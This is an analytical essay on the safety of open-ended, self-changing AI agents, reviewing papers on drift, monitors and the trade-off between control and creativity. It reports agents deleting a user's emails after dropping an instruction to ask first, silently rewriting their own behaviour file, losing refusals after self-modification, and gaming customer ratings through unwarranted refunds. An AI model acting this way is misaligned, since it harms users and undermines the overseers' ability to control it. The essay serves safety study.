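In the workshop paper *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) examined the risks and proposed remedies. The same five researchers published a later version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The new title refers to agents that people are about to use rather than to open-ended systems in general, and the later paper can draw on incidents from 2026.

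Two of these incidents involved OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and accounts. In one, a user had told the agent to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software that condenses the memory dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file defining its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues take these cases from news and web reports and call them precursors because neither agent was fully open-ended.

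They name seven risks, and their remedies correspond roughly as follows:

| Risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict later artefacts | Monitor the system as it runs and confine it to a sandbox |
| Guidance goes out of date as the system changes | Keep exploration close to behaviour known to be safe |
| The system's values shift | Keep updating its safety training |
| Nobody can trace or reproduce a result | Require readable reasoning and limit how fast complexity grows |
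| The search wastes resources | Use cheap monitors and send only doubtful cases to expensive ones |
| Society is harmed, for example by losing control of its own direction | Human oversight, audits and public consultation |
| Speed, novelty and safety conflict | Choose the balance openly for each use |

Sheth and colleagues present these remedies as research directions. Some would create new versions of the problems they are meant to solve. One proposal is to use overseers that evolve alongside the system. These overseers might be open-ended themselves, so someone would have to check whether they had drifted.

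They argue for the first risk from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which some later artefact is always harder to predict. They call an artefact $A$ acceptably safe if its expected harm $h$, given what the observer knows at time $t$, stays below a threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $M_t$ is the observer's knowledge and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable harm. A later artefact may fail this test even if an earlier one passed, so a safety check at the start doesn't cover everything that follows.

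This is a good argument for repeated checks, but unpredictable artefacts aren't necessarily dangerous. The robot's owners may be unable to guess its next fork pattern and still know that it is harmless, because the arm moves slowly and can't lift anything heavier than a fork. AlphaGo's moves surprised professional players without putting anyone at risk. The harm a surprise can do depends on what the system can do, which people can often limit in advance.

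### The argument that open-endedness is essential

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define superhuman intelligence as the ability to perform a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep surprising an observer who has learned what the dataset contains. To go further, they say, the model has to form its own hypotheses and test them against evidence, as scientists do. They add that people will need this kind of discovery to manage the risks of superhuman intelligence.

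Hughes and colleagues' argument that open-endedness is essential is strong for a system that is supposed to make discoveries indefinitely. It is weaker for superhuman intelligence as they define it, because a system might outperform people at every existing task and then produce nothing new. Even if open-endedness is essential, it doesn't follow that anyone should build an open-ended system before they can direct it. Hughes and colleagues agree, and say researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together and should not aim to build a powerful system with unsolved safety problems.

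They disagree with Sheth and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues write in their position statement that the risks must be addressed "before further development", but in their replies to critics they say they don't want to constrain development broadly. They are mainly concerned about unconstrained use where failures could be severe or irreversible.

Hughes and colleagues' definition requires learnable artefacts, so an aircraft-design program stops being open-ended for human observers when no engineer can follow its plans. On this view, some oversight is part of what makes a system open-ended. But understanding a design doesn't let an engineer change what the program designs next. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. They also want such a system to bring unexpected and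 possibly important artefacts to its users' attention, since users can't ask for something they haven't thought of.

### Does control cost creativity?

Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is again OpenClaw. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public collection of add-on skills grew to over 5,400, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a system can grow faster than its security, but not that better security would have made the skills less novel. For example, a skill that leaks passwords could be fixed without losing any of its intended functions.

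Whether control reduces useful novelty depends on the kind of control. A limit on the search space rules out some artefacts before the search begins. This loses nothing if everything excluded is worthless, and it can help the search. Hughes and colleagues note that the rules of Go make the search for new strategies manageable, and novelty search solved its maze far more often when outer walls kept the robots in. But a limit reduces useful novelty when it excludes something useful. For example, a robot that may not touch knives will never learn to make most dinners, though its owners can see what they have given up and can lift the ban later.

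A filter on what a search may keep can seem accurate on single artefacts and still do a lot of damage over a long search, because rejecting an artefact also removes everything the search might have built from it. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 5% of useful artefacts, independently each time. A result with 20 ancestors survives only if all of them pass, which has a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For a result with 74 ancestors, as many generations as Picbreeder's skull needed, the probability is about 2%. These figures exaggerate the loss, because a real search can often reach a similar result by another route.

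The damage also depends on what the filter checks. Checking whether a program runs should do little damage, because a program that crashes rarely leads to anything useful, and in self-play such a check prevented collapse. Testing whether a result is interesting is riskier, because the crescents and dishes that led to the skull might have failed the test. The risk from safety tests falls in between. A robot that had to discard every skill involving a dropped plate might never learn to carry one. Giving it plastic plates to practise with, which limits the search space, would avoid most of that damage.

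Guiding search towards chosen problems can increase variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write 1,000 tasks under each of several conditions and measured variety with the Vendi score, as Kong and colleagues did. Without examples, the most varied model scored 12.0. The researchers then used a pool of 175 example tasks, which itself scored 20.0. All four methods of using the pool moved the new tasks closer to the examples, and most also increased variety. The best method drew on the whole pool and scored 29.1.

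This makes sense if a model without guidance returns to a few favourite subjects, as the models asked for metaphors about time did. But the 175 examples were already varied, and 175 similar ones, such as ways to lay a table, would probably have had the opposite effect. Yu and colleagues also measured how varied the tasks were, not whether they were useful. Self-play on theorems provides better evidence of usefulness, because showing the proposer unsolved targets helped the solver prove more of them.

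Guidance does the most harm when it dictates how to reach a goal as well as the goal itself, as in Woolley and Stanley's search for the skull. A set of targets leaves the system free to find its own way to them, but it would still miss useful jobs that nobody had thought to list, so it is worth keeping some time for unguided exploration.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a general trade-off between control and creativity, because control can remove dead ends as well as opportunities. The two still conflict when useful and dangerous discoveries depend on the same knowledge, as with the weapons in Ecoffet and colleagues' example of a free society. A filter may block the dangerous discovery, but it can't remove the knowledge behind it without also blocking the useful one.

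### Drift in agents that change themselves

Experiments on drift in real agents have mostly studied systems that learn from their own experience, which are not necessarily open-ended. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). Two of the experiments gave the same set of harmful coding requests to an agent before and after it had changed itself:

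| What the agent changed | Requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of coding tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The memory contained strategies from ordinary software repairs, and the final workflow also looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and combined them. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was for harmful code, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

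Shao and colleagues also tested models trained with Absolute Zero's self-play, and all of them became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. These before-and-after comparisons can't show that a model became less safe because it chose its own tasks. *SEABench* cites earlier work in which ordinary training on harmless data also weakened a model's safety training.

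In another test, agents could write a software tool in one task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This shows that the agents wrote or used tools carelessly, but it doesn't measure drift, because the test didn't compare the agents with how they behaved earlier.

Most of these results show agents losing safeguards rather than gaining new aims. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests is doing more of what users ask, and nothing in the figures suggests that it has aims of its own. Likewise, the OpenClaw agent that deleted emails had lost an instruction but was still carrying out its task.

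A simulated customer-service agent came closest to acquiring a new aim. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and by round 60 its unsafe behaviour had risen sharply. In a related test with 40 cases, the researchers wrote memories of past interactions and gave them to leading models. The models often chose the action that had earned good ratings over the one that served the customer or the business, but none did so without the memories.

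In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the service agent's incentives had moved away from the business's ideal objective. But good ratings were the feedback the agent received, so it is more accurate to say that it exploited the criterion. To show that the agent had adopted refunds as a goal, the researchers would have had to test whether it kept giving them after the ratings stopped, or worked around a rule against them.

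*SEABench* improves on a simple before-and-after test by pairing each self-changing agent with an unchanged copy. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and other files. The self-changing agents first did ordinary tasks, during which they could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched off further changes and gave both agents in each pair tasks that could be completed safely. In one failure, an agent had written a tool that hid private details only when asked, though it should have hidden them by default.

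The self-changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged agents failed none, but this exaggerates the difference because a program had searched for tests that the changed agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Across all the tests the program tried during the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). These rates also come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often such agents fail in normal use, but they are reasonable evidence that the changes made failure more likely.

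Not every kind of self-change has this effect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that agents which modified themselves while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become less safe. It did find drift in its tests of memory and tools. The Moltbook test used only a few open-source models, so its result may not hold for the strongest models.

Simple repairs recovered some of the lost safety. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, it refused 66.9% of the harmful requests, up from 54.4% but well below the original 99.4%. In *SEABench*, a monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about nine in ten failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools, because an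 agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool it uses.

### Whose priorities count

These repairs restore safeguards that almost everyone wants, but it is harder to agree on what a system should explore. In Ecoffet and colleagues' scheme, the ideal objective is the experimenter's. Even if the program rewarded exactly what the experimenter wanted and the agent pursued it, the system could still ignore everyone else. For example, a household robot could follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still put every plate out of a wheelchair user's reach.

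Hughes and colleagues don't say what should happen when the interests of individuals and society conflict. Sheth and colleagues go a little further and want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, covering safety standards and "societal values". They also want the public consulted because these systems are costly and risky. An auditor could check a system against a list of values, but Sheth and colleagues propose no procedure for writing that list.

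Work on institutions for AI agents has concentrated on control. A companion report to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including giving an agent as few permissions as possible, being able to interrupt it, and human oversight. Such rules would help the robot's owners stop it from opening cupboards, but the household would still have to agree on what it should learn instead.

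Public research funding may be a better model, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying it. Funders also choose among projects whose results nobody can predict, and many use published criteria and outside reviewers, so people can at least see and dispute the choices. OpenAI's consultation with mathematicians covered only how to share results, after the company had chosen the problems.
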